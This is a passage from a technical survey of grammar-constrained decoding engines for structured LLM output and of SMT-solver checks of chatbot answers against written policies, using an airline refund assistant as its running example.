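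In *Pre³*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the stack-dependent tokens altogether. A general pushdown automaton may have several possible moves for the same symbol, so the engine has to follow several stacks until later text shows which move was right. Pre³ labels each move with the stack contents it requires, so exactly one move is possible at each step. This requires a deterministic grammar, which common formats such as JSON have.

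XGrammar-2 deals with a different problem, which is that the format keeps changing. An assistant may have dozens of tools, meaning programs it can call, and each tool has its own schema. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, made three main changes:

- *Tag-triggered switching.* The model writes freely until it produces a tag that opens a call to a particular tool. The engine then enforces that tool's schema until the call is complete, and returns to free text.
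- *A cache shared across grammars.* When each test request had a random selection from 100 tools, no complete grammar ever recurred, but 43% to 52% of the smaller structures did. The engine recognises these parts and reuses their masks.
- *Just-in-time compilation.* The engine computes most masks only when generation first reaches the position that needs them. Many positions never come up.

Computing masks later moves work from preparation to generation. On a collection of about 11,000 JSON schemas, just-in-time compilation reduced preparation time from 4,960 to 612 milliseconds but raised the average time per mask from 0.05 to 0.72 milliseconds. The shared cache and a compact way of handling repeated elements then reduced preparation time to 5.4 milliseconds and the average time per mask to 0.13 milliseconds.

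Tag-triggered switching also narrows the guarantee, which covers the arguments of a tool call once the model has opened it but does not force the model to open one. If the assistant tells a customer in free text that a refund is on its way, the mask does not constrain that sentence.

In August 2026, Li, Dong and colleagues replaced the token-by-token checks with a single pass over the parser stack in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*. They proved that, for any given token, a finite automaton can read the stack and determine whether the token is allowed, even when the grammar itself needs a pushdown automaton. They combined the automata for all tokens into one, whose final state points to a complete, precomputed mask. The time per mask therefore doesn't depend on vocabulary size. Like Pre³, the method works only for deterministic grammars.

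### Compile time and time per token

Constrained decoding can delay a response before the first token, while the engine compiles the grammar, and again at every token. These delays need to be measured separately, because an engine can do well on one and badly on the other.

Compile times vary with the output format and the engine. In tests by Wang and colleagues on an A100 GPU with one request at a time, XGrammar added 2,700 milliseconds before the first token for a complex document outline and 140 milliseconds for ordinary JSON schemas. WGrammar, which prepares templates in advance and fills in the details for each request, added 11 milliseconds for the outline and 1.4 milliseconds for the schemas. For tool-calling formats on an AMD EPYC 9654 processor, XGrammar took more than 1,000 milliseconds to compile and XGrammar-2 took about 10.

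At the other extreme, parser stack classification needed an average of 28 to 53 seconds per JSON schema on a Xeon Gold 6348 processor, depending on the model's vocabulary, and up to 80 minutes for the database language SQL. This has to happen only once for each combination of grammar and vocabulary.

The next table compares the time per token with and without constraints. All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

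| Engine | Measured by | GPU | Requests at once | Without constraint | With constraint | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | Dong and colleagues | H100 | 1 | 6.2 ms | 6.3 ms | 2% |
| XGrammar | Dong and colleagues | H100 | 16 | 9.0 ms | 9.2 ms | 2% |
| XGrammar | Wang and colleagues | A100 | 1 | 11.7 ms | 13.3 ms | 14% |
| XGrammar | Chen and colleagues | 2 × H800 | 16 | 11.38 ms | 15.19 ms | 33% |
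| XGrammar | Chen and colleagues | 2 × H800 | 512 | 92.23 ms | 147.64 ms | 60% |
| Pre³ | Chen and colleagues | 2 × H800 | 512 | 92.23 ms | 104.46 ms | 13% |

Chen and colleagues describe an increase from 92.23 to 147.64 milliseconds as "up to 37.5% higher latency". They seem to have divided the difference by the larger figure. Relative to unconstrained generation, the natural baseline, the increase is 60%.

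Large batches are harder because the GPU processes the requests together, while the engine has to produce a separate mask for each. But batch size can't explain everything, since the two tests with 16 requests found different increases, 2% and 33%. The serving software probably matters a great deal. Dong and colleagues report less than 0.04 milliseconds per mask for JSON, so even 512 masks computed one after another would take about 20 milliseconds, and good software could compute them while a 92-millisecond model step is running.

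The engines from 2026 nearly remove the overhead, at least at moderate loads. Li, Xu and colleagues report that XGrammar-2 added at most 6% to total response time on an RTX 5090 GPU, and their throughput tests went up to 128 simultaneous requests. Li, Dong and colleagues tested up to 256 on an A100 and measured close to unconstrained throughput, mostly with very small models, where the overhead of masking is most visible. Neither group repeated the test with 512 requests, so an operator with that load would need to measure the overhead.

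Comparing engines only by how long they take to compute a mask can mislead. In a single-threaded test on JSON schemas, parser stack classification took 2.2 to 2.3 microseconds per mask. LLGuidance, another widely used engine, took about 72 microseconds, and XGrammar took 26 to 54 *milliseconds*, roughly a thousand times the figure its own developers reported. The two tests used different schemas and versions of XGrammar, so the ranking may not carry over to another workload. For a refund record of 50 tokens, the difference between 72 and 2 microseconds per mask adds up to 3.5 milliseconds, too little for a customer to notice.

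### Which commercial interfaces enforce a schema

As of late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offer schema enforcement. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation says the feature uses constrained decoding and lists it as generally available for recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5. The feature applies to the model's response, and Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same technique for tool-call arguments. The first request with a new schema is slower, and Anthropic then keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

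In its *Structured outputs* guide, OpenAI promises responses that follow the developer's schema and includes sample code for GPT-6 Astra. The guide focuses on how to use the feature. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the original 2024 announcement, explains that the feature relies on both constraining the output and training on complicated schemas. Sanders confirmed at the time that OpenAI converts each schema into a context-free grammar.

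Companies that run open models themselves can get the same enforcement from common serving programs. According to MLC's *XGrammar-2* announcement, these include vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM.

The two commercial interfaces accept different schemas. OpenAI supports schemas that refer to themselves and, except in fine-tuned models, minimum and maximum values for numbers. Anthropic supports neither and returns an error if a schema uses either.

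Both companies also list exceptions to the guarantee. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal may not follow the schema. If the response reaches its token limit, the record may break off in the middle. The proof covers only outputs that end by themselves, so a truncated record doesn't contradict it. Anthropic adds that values from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation, without an error. The receiving program should therefore check why generation stopped and validate the finished record against the schema. Validation takes little compute, and an auditor can repeat it later without trusting the engine.

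### What this guarantees for R1 to R4

For the airline, constrained decoding guarantees that a finished record has the required format. How far it can enforce the four rules depends on what the grammar contains.

A mask can enforce R1's limit, the price paid, if that number is in the grammar. For a $420 ticket, the rule for the amount would be:

```
number ::= [1-9] | [1-9][0-9] | [1-3][0-9][0-9] | 4[01][0-9] | 420
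```

But the price differs between tickets, so a trusted program has to look it up and build a new grammar for each request, which makes fast compilation valuable. The mask guarantees only that the amount doesn't exceed the number the program supplied.

The same problem is worse for R2. A fixed maximum of $500 would allow the proposed $420 refund, even though the customer has already received $130 today. The program could read the ledger and set the maximum to $370, but the ledger may change while the model is writing, as in the earlier case of two simultaneous $300 refunds. Agent-C, which uses constrained generation to enforce rules on the order of actions, shows that masks can depend on history, but something outside the grammar still has to supply that history.

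A tight bound can also truncate a number that exceeds it. Suppose the model is generating 420 one digit at a time under a maximum of 370. The mask allows the 4, because 4 and 40 to 49 are valid amounts. It then allows the 2 but blocks the 0, so the customer gets a well-formed proposal for $42.

R3 depends on records that are not in the grammar. A program could check those records first and offer the model a refund format only if a refund is allowed, but that program, not the mask, would then enforce R3. Checking the finished proposal against the same records would give an equally strong guarantee and be easier to audit.

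For R4, the mask can enforce the fixed list of approved messages suggested earlier. If the reason is free text, the grammar allows almost any sentence, including a promise the airline never made.

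## When a correctly formatted output is still wrong

The proof that a mask yields only valid records holds only if the engine enforces the whole schema. JSON Schema has dozens of features, and many engines don't enforce all of them. A developer who uses an unsupported feature may get an error message or, with no warning, a record that violates the schema.

### Schemas that engines don't fully support

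*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas from real software and measured how many each engine could handle. Declared coverage is the share of schemas an engine accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which the output also passes an independent validator. The paper also defines true coverage, the share for which the engine permits exactly the outputs the schema permits, but testing can't establish this because most schemas have infinitely many valid outputs.

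The table shows two of their collections: schemas for function calls, which resemble the refund record, and GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
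| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's interface rejected most of the large schemas, but its output was valid for every one it accepted. XGrammar accepted far more of them and often produced invalid output. Rejecting a schema early is inconvenient but much safer, because the developer learns about the problem before any customer does.

The comparison has some limits. OpenAI's interface ran an OpenAI model, while the results in the other rows came from a small Llama model. Outlines often hit a 40-second time limit. The Guidance project publishes the benchmark on which Guidance did best. The engines have also changed since early 2025.

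An operator can also do without a mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, in *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (2025), let the model write freely, validated the result, and retried up to five times with any validation errors added to the prompt. On the same 9,558 schemas, GPT-5 nano's built-in schema enforcement produced valid output for 50.2% (its coverage), in 1.7 seconds on average. Without enforcement, coverage was 86% on the first attempt and 94% after retries, in 3.6 seconds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, coverage rose from 77.9% to 98% and the time from 1.9 to 3.1 seconds. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* summarises the result as 95% coverage, typically with one to three extra seconds.

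The retry loop gives the same guarantee as a correct mask because the pipeline accepts only validated records. In the remaining few percent of cases, the pipeline receives no record and detects that none arrived.

Context-free grammars can express minimum and maximum values for whole numbers, as the grammar for amounts up to $420 showed. Lee and colleagues, however, list minimum and maximum values among the rules these grammars can't express, and they attribute part of the gap to this theoretical limit. In practice, engines have to translate each such rule correctly, and many translations are missing or very large. Validating the finished record catches the errors that missing rules cause.

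### False acceptances and false rejections

An engine can allow a token that leads to an invalid output (a false acceptance) or forbid a token that could have led to a valid one (a false rejection). Validation catches only false acceptances. If an engine wrongly forbade the token `420`, the model would have to write some other amount, and the record would still pass validation.

Picard's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines* describes a way to find both false acceptances and false rejections by comparing the masks of three engines. Suppose a schema requires a date and the text so far is `"2026`. One engine allows a slash next and another forbids it. The test lets the first engine continue until the value is complete, for example `"2026/05/26"`, and then passes the value to a validator. The validator rejects it because JSON Schema requires hyphens in dates, so allowing the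 slash was a false acceptance. If the completed value had been valid, forbidding the slash would have been a false rejection by the other engine.

Picard's team at the company .txt ran this test on 5,047 schemas, at about 432,000 positions:

| Engine | Schemas it could not compile | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| LLGuidance | 424 | 429 | 1,470,773 |
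| XGrammar | 38 | 3,417,108 | 90,877 |

.txt sells dotjson, the engine that won. The company also decided which disagreements were deliberate departures from the standard, such as allowing only ordinary email addresses, and excluded more than three million of these for each engine. The test can't find a mistake that all three engines share. The totals also make the errors look worse than they are, because they count tokens, and one missing rule can produce thousands of errors at a single position.

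Each counted error comes with a completed value that anyone can validate, so the errors are fairly solid evidence. Their effect on real outputs is less certain. On a tool-calling test with Qwen3-14B, Picard reports 78.2% accuracy without a mask, 80.2% with dotjson, 75.8% with XGrammar and 75.3% with LLGuidance.

### How a correct mask can reverse a decision

Even an error-free mask changes the model's probabilities, as the earlier example with "a" and "ba" showed. The change can be large enough to reverse a decision.

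Suppose the airline adds a decision field that may contain only `reject` or `pay`. Without a mask, the model starts the field with `re` 90% of the time and `pay` 10% of the time. After `re`, it continues with `ject` only 1% of the time and nearly always with `fund`, which the schema doesn't allow.

The mask allows `re` because the text can still become `reject`. It then blocks `fund` because `refund` is not an allowed output, so the model has to write `ject`. The model therefore outputs `reject` 90% of the time, although it put nearly all of its probability on giving the money back.

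The alternative is to restrict the model's own distribution to valid outputs and renormalize. `reject` has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and `pay` has 0.1, so the share of `reject` becomes 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the correction that turns the first result into the second. At each step, the engine should multiply the probability of every allowed token by the chance that the model, continuing unconstrained after that token, would finish with a valid output. In the example, this chance is 1% after `re` and 100% after `pay`. For longer outputs, nobody can calculate it exactly, because it is a sum over every possible continuation.

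Several methods use repeated sampling instead:

- *Rejection sampling* lets the model write freely and discards invalid outputs. The accepted outputs have exactly the right distribution. The example needs about nine attempts on average, but, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out, there is no limit on how many a method like this may need.
- *Adaptive rejection sampling* also remembers which beginnings led to invalid outputs and avoids them in later attempts. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps the distribution exact while doing this.
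- *Markov chain Monte Carlo* starts from a valid output and repeatedly proposes changes to it, accepting them at rates that move the results towards the right distribution.
- *Sequential Monte Carlo* develops many partial outputs in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops the others. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) uses information about the whole constraint to choose better candidates, so it needs far fewer of them.

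These methods can be slow. Özgü and colleagues tested ASAp, which adjusts its probabilities after every sample. On 14 small grammars for logical formulas, it took 16.6 seconds per output, while plain masking took 3.0. For database queries, it took about 80 seconds, while plain masking took 3.9. With one unsimplified grammar, a single output took about 84 minutes.

The paper's own method, SHIM, estimates the correction in advance by using 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to learn how often the model finishes validly from each position in the grammar. A simple version took 2.5 seconds per output and matched or beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. On average, the measured distance from the model's restricted distribution was four to five times smaller than with masking. A team has to repeat the fitting for every grammar and model, but this takes only minutes once the samples are ready.

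Training can also reduce the problem. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) used no labelled answers to train models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to prefer valid outputs to which the original model assigns high probability and from which it can reconstruct the input. Scores on three tasks were on average 9.8 points higher than with always choosing the most likely allowed token, and the training added no overhead to generation.

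For the airline, the easiest solution is to allow the word `refund`. A schema that uses the words the model would generate anyway leaves little to correct. Of these methods, only further training might help when the model gives the wrong decision a higher probability, because the others only restore the model's original probabilities.

### Valid records with the wrong contents

*The Constraint Tax* (Jaideep Ray, 2026) measured how enforcing an output format affects models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 simple problems in five ways, giving 15,000 outputs. The most important comparison is between asking for JSON in the prompt and enforcing a schema that contains only the answer.

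Enforcement raised the share of valid records from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The second comparison counts correct answers even in malformed records, which a payment program could not use. Sorting the outputs by what a pipeline would receive gives a different picture:

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
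| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Malformed | 38.5% | under 0.1% |

The pipeline's share of usable answers fell by only one percentage point, which is within the statistical uncertainty. However, nearly all the malformed records became correctly formatted records with wrong answers. Software can detect a malformed record and retry the request, but it passes a correctly formatted wrong answer to the next program.

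The share of answers that were both valid and correct fell by 6.1 and 12.6 points for the two Qwen models. It rose by about 16 points for SmolLM2, because that model had often put correct answers into malformed records.

The calendar task gave a more worrying result. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn 200 meeting requests into records for a calendar program. All the records were valid both with the prompt alone and with the schema enforced, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% to 48.0%. One request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the record booked 180 minutes. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong.

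Copying a duration from a request takes hardly any reasoning, so an error confined almost entirely to one field suggests a specific fault in the setup more than a general loss of ability.

### Whether the mask is to blame

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a study of eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. It attributes most of the reported losses to unequal comparisons that changed the prompt or the expected format along with the mask.

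Their argument starts from a fixed prompt, a fixed piece of reasoning and a correct answer Y*. Let Z_t be the total probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at step t on the way to Y*. Masking divides the probability of each token in Y* by Z_t, which is at most 1. Therefore:

P_masked(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

Masking can't make the correct answer less likely, as long as the mask allows that answer. The correct answer becomes more likely if the mask removes a token with positive probability at any step in generating that answer.

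This is true, but a mask can still make the pipeline carry out more wrong decisions. Suppose `pay` is the right decision in the earlier example. Without a mask, the model writes `pay` 10% of the time, `reject` 0.9% of the time, and the invalid `refund` otherwise. With the mask, it writes `pay` 10% of the time and `reject` 90%. The correct answer is as likely as before, which satisfies the inequality, but wrong decisions that the pipeline would carry out are a hundred times more common. Ray's totals show a similar pattern, so most of the apparent conflict between the two papers arises because they measure different things.

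The assumption that the mask allows the correct answer also depends on the grader. A model may write a correct record inside a Markdown code block, which many programs would accept but a strict mask forbids. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues count such a record as wrong. With a grader that accepts such records, the same mask could lower measured accuracy.

A schema with only an answer field also leaves no room for intermediate steps. If the model would otherwise have worked through the problem first, enforcing the schema removes that reasoning.

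The inequality applies to random sampling, but most of the experiments used temperature zero. At that setting, if the unconstrained output was already allowed, the most likely token was allowed at every step, so the mask didn't change the output. Under a strict grader, enforcement therefore had to score at least as well as unconstrained decoding, and the experiments mainly show how large the gain is.

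Much of the gain came from constraining the answer more tightly. In one task, Llama3-8B had to join the last letters of four names. When it reasoned freely first, enforcing only the answer's format left its accuracy at 53.6%, while also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one output, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". With the four-letter requirement, it wrote "oyaa".

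The calendar result remains difficult to explain. Every record in the prompt-only setting passed validation. With the same prompt and a mask that allows everything the validator accepts, correct records could not have become less likely, either with random sampling or at temperature zero. A difference of 43.5 points over 200 requests is far too large to be chance. Either the mask blocked records that the validator accepted, or something besides the mask differed between the two settings. The mask could block valid records if, for example, the engine allows only one order of fields and the validator accepts any order. The losses of the two Qwen models in the main experiment need a similar explanation.

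An engine problem would fit another of Ray's findings, that SmolLM2's accuracy changed when a different serving program enforced the same schema. The practical warning still holds, because a company deploys the engine and the model together. But the experiment doesn't show that masking itself caused the wrong meetings.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, more directly separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on science, mathematics and logic problems, first requesting a format in the prompt, then keeping the same prompt and also enforcing the format. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. They tried to recover answers from malformed outputs when grading, so a small loss from the mask doesn't contradict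 the inequality.

They also found that three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on mathematics problems when OpenAI's interface enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With JSON, its accuracy stayed close to normal, perhaps because its training had concentrated on JSON.

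Model size explains only part of the disagreement. Ray tested no model above 3 billion parameters, but Nguyen, Silva and colleagues included several between 1.7 and 3 billion and still found gains. Training also seems to matter. Schall and de Melo (2025) found in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* that models trained only to continue text often benefited from constraints, while models also trained to follow instructions often did worse with them on tasks requiring longer answers. An operator with a large recent model and a simple JSON schema should probably expect little loss, but testing the actual pipeline costs little compared with a series of wrong refunds.

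### Reasoning first and constraining last

The papers disagree about the cause but recommend much the same remedy, which is to let the model solve the problem in free text and enforce the format only on the final record.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reason with the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81. A model that had to begin with the JSON record answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1 rather than x. When it wrote a free-form draft first, it put the correct answer, 14, in the record.

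The draft helps because it contains the intermediate steps and makes the required format more likely. Once the model has finished explaining, a record is a natural next step, so Z_t in the inequality is closer to 1 and the mask changes the probabilities less. This method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's share of valid and correct answers on school mathematics problems from 15.2% to 39.0%.

Operators can arrange this in several ways:

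- *Two calls.* The first call solves the problem and the second copies the result into the schema. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, compared with a single call, and worsened 2. It roughly doubles the number of tokens.
- *A separate thinking phase.* Some models reason in a hidden section before they write the visible output. Switching this on improved 43 of the 72 combinations but worsened 11.
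- *A switch within one output.* The model reasons freely until it produces a certain token, and the engine then begins to enforce the schema. In the tests by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

Some models do worse when they reason in a field inside the JSON record than when they reason before it. On the task with four names, Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% when it reasoned inside the enforced record and 65.2% when it reasoned before it. For the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, the scores were 93.3% and 95.7%. One model, Qwen3-8B, did slightly better with the reasoning inside.

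The refund assistant could write out the price, the earlier refund and the reason for the cancellation before producing its three fields. This makes a sensible refund amount more likely, but the reasoning can still be wrong, and the record can differ from it. Checking the finished amount against written rules is a separate step.

### What to log

Ray recommends reporting validity and correctness separately. For a pipeline like the airline's, useful rates would be:

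- schemas that the engine rejected, or accepted without enforcing every rule;
- outputs that were valid on the first attempt, and after retries;
- outputs with the correct answer, whatever their format;
- outputs that were both valid and correct;
- outputs that were valid but wrong;
- outputs that broke off early or contained a refusal.

Software can record validity, retries and broken outputs for every request, but measuring correctness requires a sample of requests with known answers. The team should also run this sample with the format requested only in the prompt, to see what enforcement changes. It should record the versions of the model, tokenizer, engine and schema with each result, because updating any of them can change the rates. In the calendar task, a team that logged only validity would have recorded 100% before and after enforcement, while the share of wrong meetings rose from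 8.5% to 52%.

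## Checking an answer against written rules with a logic solver

Comparing a refund amount with a ticket price takes one line of code, but an answer in prose is harder to check. In "You can still get a refund, because we cancelled your flight", the cancellation is a fact, but the claim about the refund is right only if the airline's rules support it. One approach is to translate the rules and the sentence into logic and pass them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once.

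### Turning "does it follow?" into "can it fail?"

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver handles conditions that mix true-or-false statements with arithmetic. Given x > 30 and x < 40, it returns "satisfiable" and an example, such as x = 31. Given x > 30 and x < 20, it returns "unsatisfiable".

A checker needs to know whether a conclusion follows from the rules and the facts. It follows if there is no possible situation in which the rules and facts hold but the conclusion is false. The checker therefore adds the *negation* of the conclusion and asks the solver whether everything can hold together. With M for the rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion:

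M and P imply C ⇔ M ∧ P ∧ ¬C is unsatisfiable

For R3 and the test case, the solver receives:

```
rule                 permitted = (days <= 30 or cancelled)
premises             days = 32, cancelled = true
negated conclusion   permitted = false
```

If `permitted` is false, the rule requires `cancelled` to be false, but the premises make it true. The conditions are unsatisfiable, so R3 permits the refund. Without the premise about the cancellation, the solver would find a counterexample (a concrete case in which the conclusion fails) with `cancelled = false`.

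Solvers can also return "unknown" because they run out of time or the arithmetic is too hard. A checker has to treat that result as the absence of a proof.

### Translating the policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a system of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS announced its general release in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

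The first stage runs once per policy. The system splits the policy document into passages, and a language model translates each passage into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for solvers. The system returns malformed rules to the model with an error message. It then merges the results from all the passages, combining variables with similar meanings and renaming those that share a name but mean different things.

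People can then vet the result in several ways:

- An automatic check reports unused variables and contradictory rules.
- Non-experts can read the rules in plain English. Fixed templates produce this text, so no model can introduce new mistakes.
- Users can write questions and answers with the results they expect. A failed test means that either the rules or the translation of the test is wrong.
- The solver can generate scenarios directly from the rules. If a person disagrees with one of these, the fault must be in the rules.

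AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also describes a report that links every rule to the sentences that support it. Vetting the rules from a long document is still a lot of work. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced an option that automatically revises the rules until they pass the user's tests. This saves effort, but it makes the tests part of the specification. A wrong rule can go uncorrected if no test covers it, and a test with the wrong expected answer can cause a correct rule to be changed into a wrong one.

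### Translating the answer

In the second stage, which runs for every answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the policy's variables. The system then scores its confidence in each premise-conclusion pair (P, C) as the share of the translations that imply "if P, then C" without contradicting P. The solver makes this comparison, so "more than 30 days" and "not 30 days or fewer" count as the same. If two models translate an answer as "entry is not allowed" and the third as "entry is allowed", the first reading scores 2/3 and the second 1/3.

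By default, all three translations must agree. The solver then sorts the pair into one of four results, and a fifth covers disagreement:

| Result | Meaning | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion must be true | Send the answer |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | Rewrite or block it |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false | Add the missing condition, or ask the user |
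| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | Look for a contradiction in the input or the policy |
| Ambiguous | The translations disagree too much | Clarify the question or the variables |

The system has to test for "impossible" first, because contradictory premises imply every conclusion. Otherwise, it would accept any answer to a question with such premises as valid. Two other results cover text that is too complex and text that the models can't express in the policy's variables.

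*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar translation to each step of a model's reasoning, because the model can reach a correct answer through a flawed argument.

### The visitor with $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the system with a park's admission policy. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, in multiples of five. Each credit costs $0.60 and is worth $1. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense".

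A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season. The chatbot answers that it is not.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Discount | −$15.00 (40%) | −$9.375 (25%) |
| Processing fee | +$10.00 | +$10.00 |
| Fee before tax | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Part paid with credits | none | −$15.00 |
| Price of the credits | none | +$9.00 |
| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
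| Tax | +$3.25 | +$3.2125 |
| **Total** | **$35.75** | **$35.3375** |

Without credits, the visitor is 35 cents short. Using 15 credits reduces the discount but brings the total within budget. No other number of credits works, since ten save too little and twenty would cover more than half of the fee. "You cannot enter" therefore doesn't follow from the policy, and the system returns "satisfiable" with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and one in which they don't.

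Two Claude models from 2025, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, approved the chatbot's answer when asked to judge it. Both considered the credits but dismissed them because the discount would shrink, and neither calculated the total.

The verdict also depends on the meaning of "final expense". If the park taxed the full fee of $38.125 rather than the $32.125 the visitor spends, the total with credits would be $35.94, and the chatbot's answer would be correct. The solver can compute the total under either reading, but it can't determine which reading is correct.

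### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 question-answer pairs about written policies, using translations of the policies that nobody had vetted. The answer was correct in 377 pairs. Most of the other answers were correct ones that the team had altered, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the claim. The team ran each method three times on every pair, giving 1,689 decisions per method.

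| Method | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong | Correct answers approved (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, all three translations agree | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| AWS, two of three agree | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 16.9% |
| AWS, one translation | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% | 32.4% |
| LINC | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% | 6.6% |
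| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 93.0% | 10.8% | 86.3% |

LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic, failed to produce a usable translation in 696 cases. SelfCheckGPT samples several responses from a model and compares them for inconsistencies.

An and colleagues define "soundness" in this table as one minus the share of *all requests* that the checker wrongly approves. This definition is unusual; in the strict sense, a single wrong approval makes a checker unsound. If a checker receives 1,000 requests and approves 150, 10 of them wrongly, its soundness is 1 − 10/1,000 = 99%, even though 6.7% of its approvals (10 of 150) are wrong.

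They chose this measure because companies running chatbots reasonably want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. But a customer who has just received an approved answer, or a payment program that acts only on approvals, needs to know how likely an approved answer is to be wrong.

A checker can also score higher on this measure by approving less, as An and colleagues acknowledge. If half of the three judges' approvals were discarded at random, 15 wrong approvals would remain on average. Soundness would rise to 99.1%, above the paper's 99% target, with a recall of 16.2%. The AWS system does somewhat better than random rejection. To match its 10 wrong approvals, the judges would have to lose two thirds of their approvals at random, which would leave a recall of about 11%, compared with 14.9% for the AWS system. Its advantage on this test is therefore much smaller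 than it appears from the soundness figures.

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct, and in the paper's main test that share was 42.4%. A checker that rejected everything would have scored 33%.

A deployed assistant may get better results than these, because about a third of the test answers were wrong and most assistants probably do better than that. If only 5% of answers were wrong and the system's error rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of its approvals would be wrong. But An and colleagues caution that altered answers may not resemble models' real mistakes, so an operator should measure the rates on real answers.

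### Raising the approval rate

At 14.9% recall, the airline would have to rewrite about six out of seven correct answers or refer them to an employee. An and colleagues suggest two remedies.

A language model can revise each rejected answer using the solver's explanation. On policies from six businesses, this raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" results, where the solver's two scenarios show which condition is missing. On the original test set, the share rose less, from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds.

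Revising an answer until a checker accepts it can also produce an unsupported answer that gets past the checker. The test set included 14 questions that the documents didn't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, the AWS system accepted an answer to one of them. Three model judges unanimously accepted answers to nine, and three other model-based methods each accepted answers to all 14.

The other remedy is human vetting, which took several hours for an airline's refund policy. It raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. But the test had only 62 items, and the people doing the vetting had access to about two thirds of them. Only 18 of the answers should have been rejected, so a system that wrongly approves 15% of such answers would still have about a 5% chance of approving none of them.

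Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average because it requires three language-model calls. Each revised answer needs a new check, so three rounds could keep a customer waiting for most of a minute.

### Checking the rules without any answer

A solver can also check a set of rules before anyone asks a question, which avoids having to translate answers. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) introduces CIV-Bench, a collection of 832 small clinical rule sets, each with a safety property, for example that a patient's documented social need stays open across visits until someone resolves it. In 612 of the rule sets, some input or sequence of visits violates its safety property.

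To test a property, the program asserts its negation and uses the solver to search for an input that satisfies the negation, the same method it uses to check an answer's conclusion. The solver found all 612 violations with no false alarms, taking an average of 3 milliseconds per rule set. Testing 1,000 random inputs or sequences missed 43 violations, mostly ones that required a particular sequence of visits. Three physicians reviewed 30 of the rule sets and found 16 of 20 violations by majority vote.

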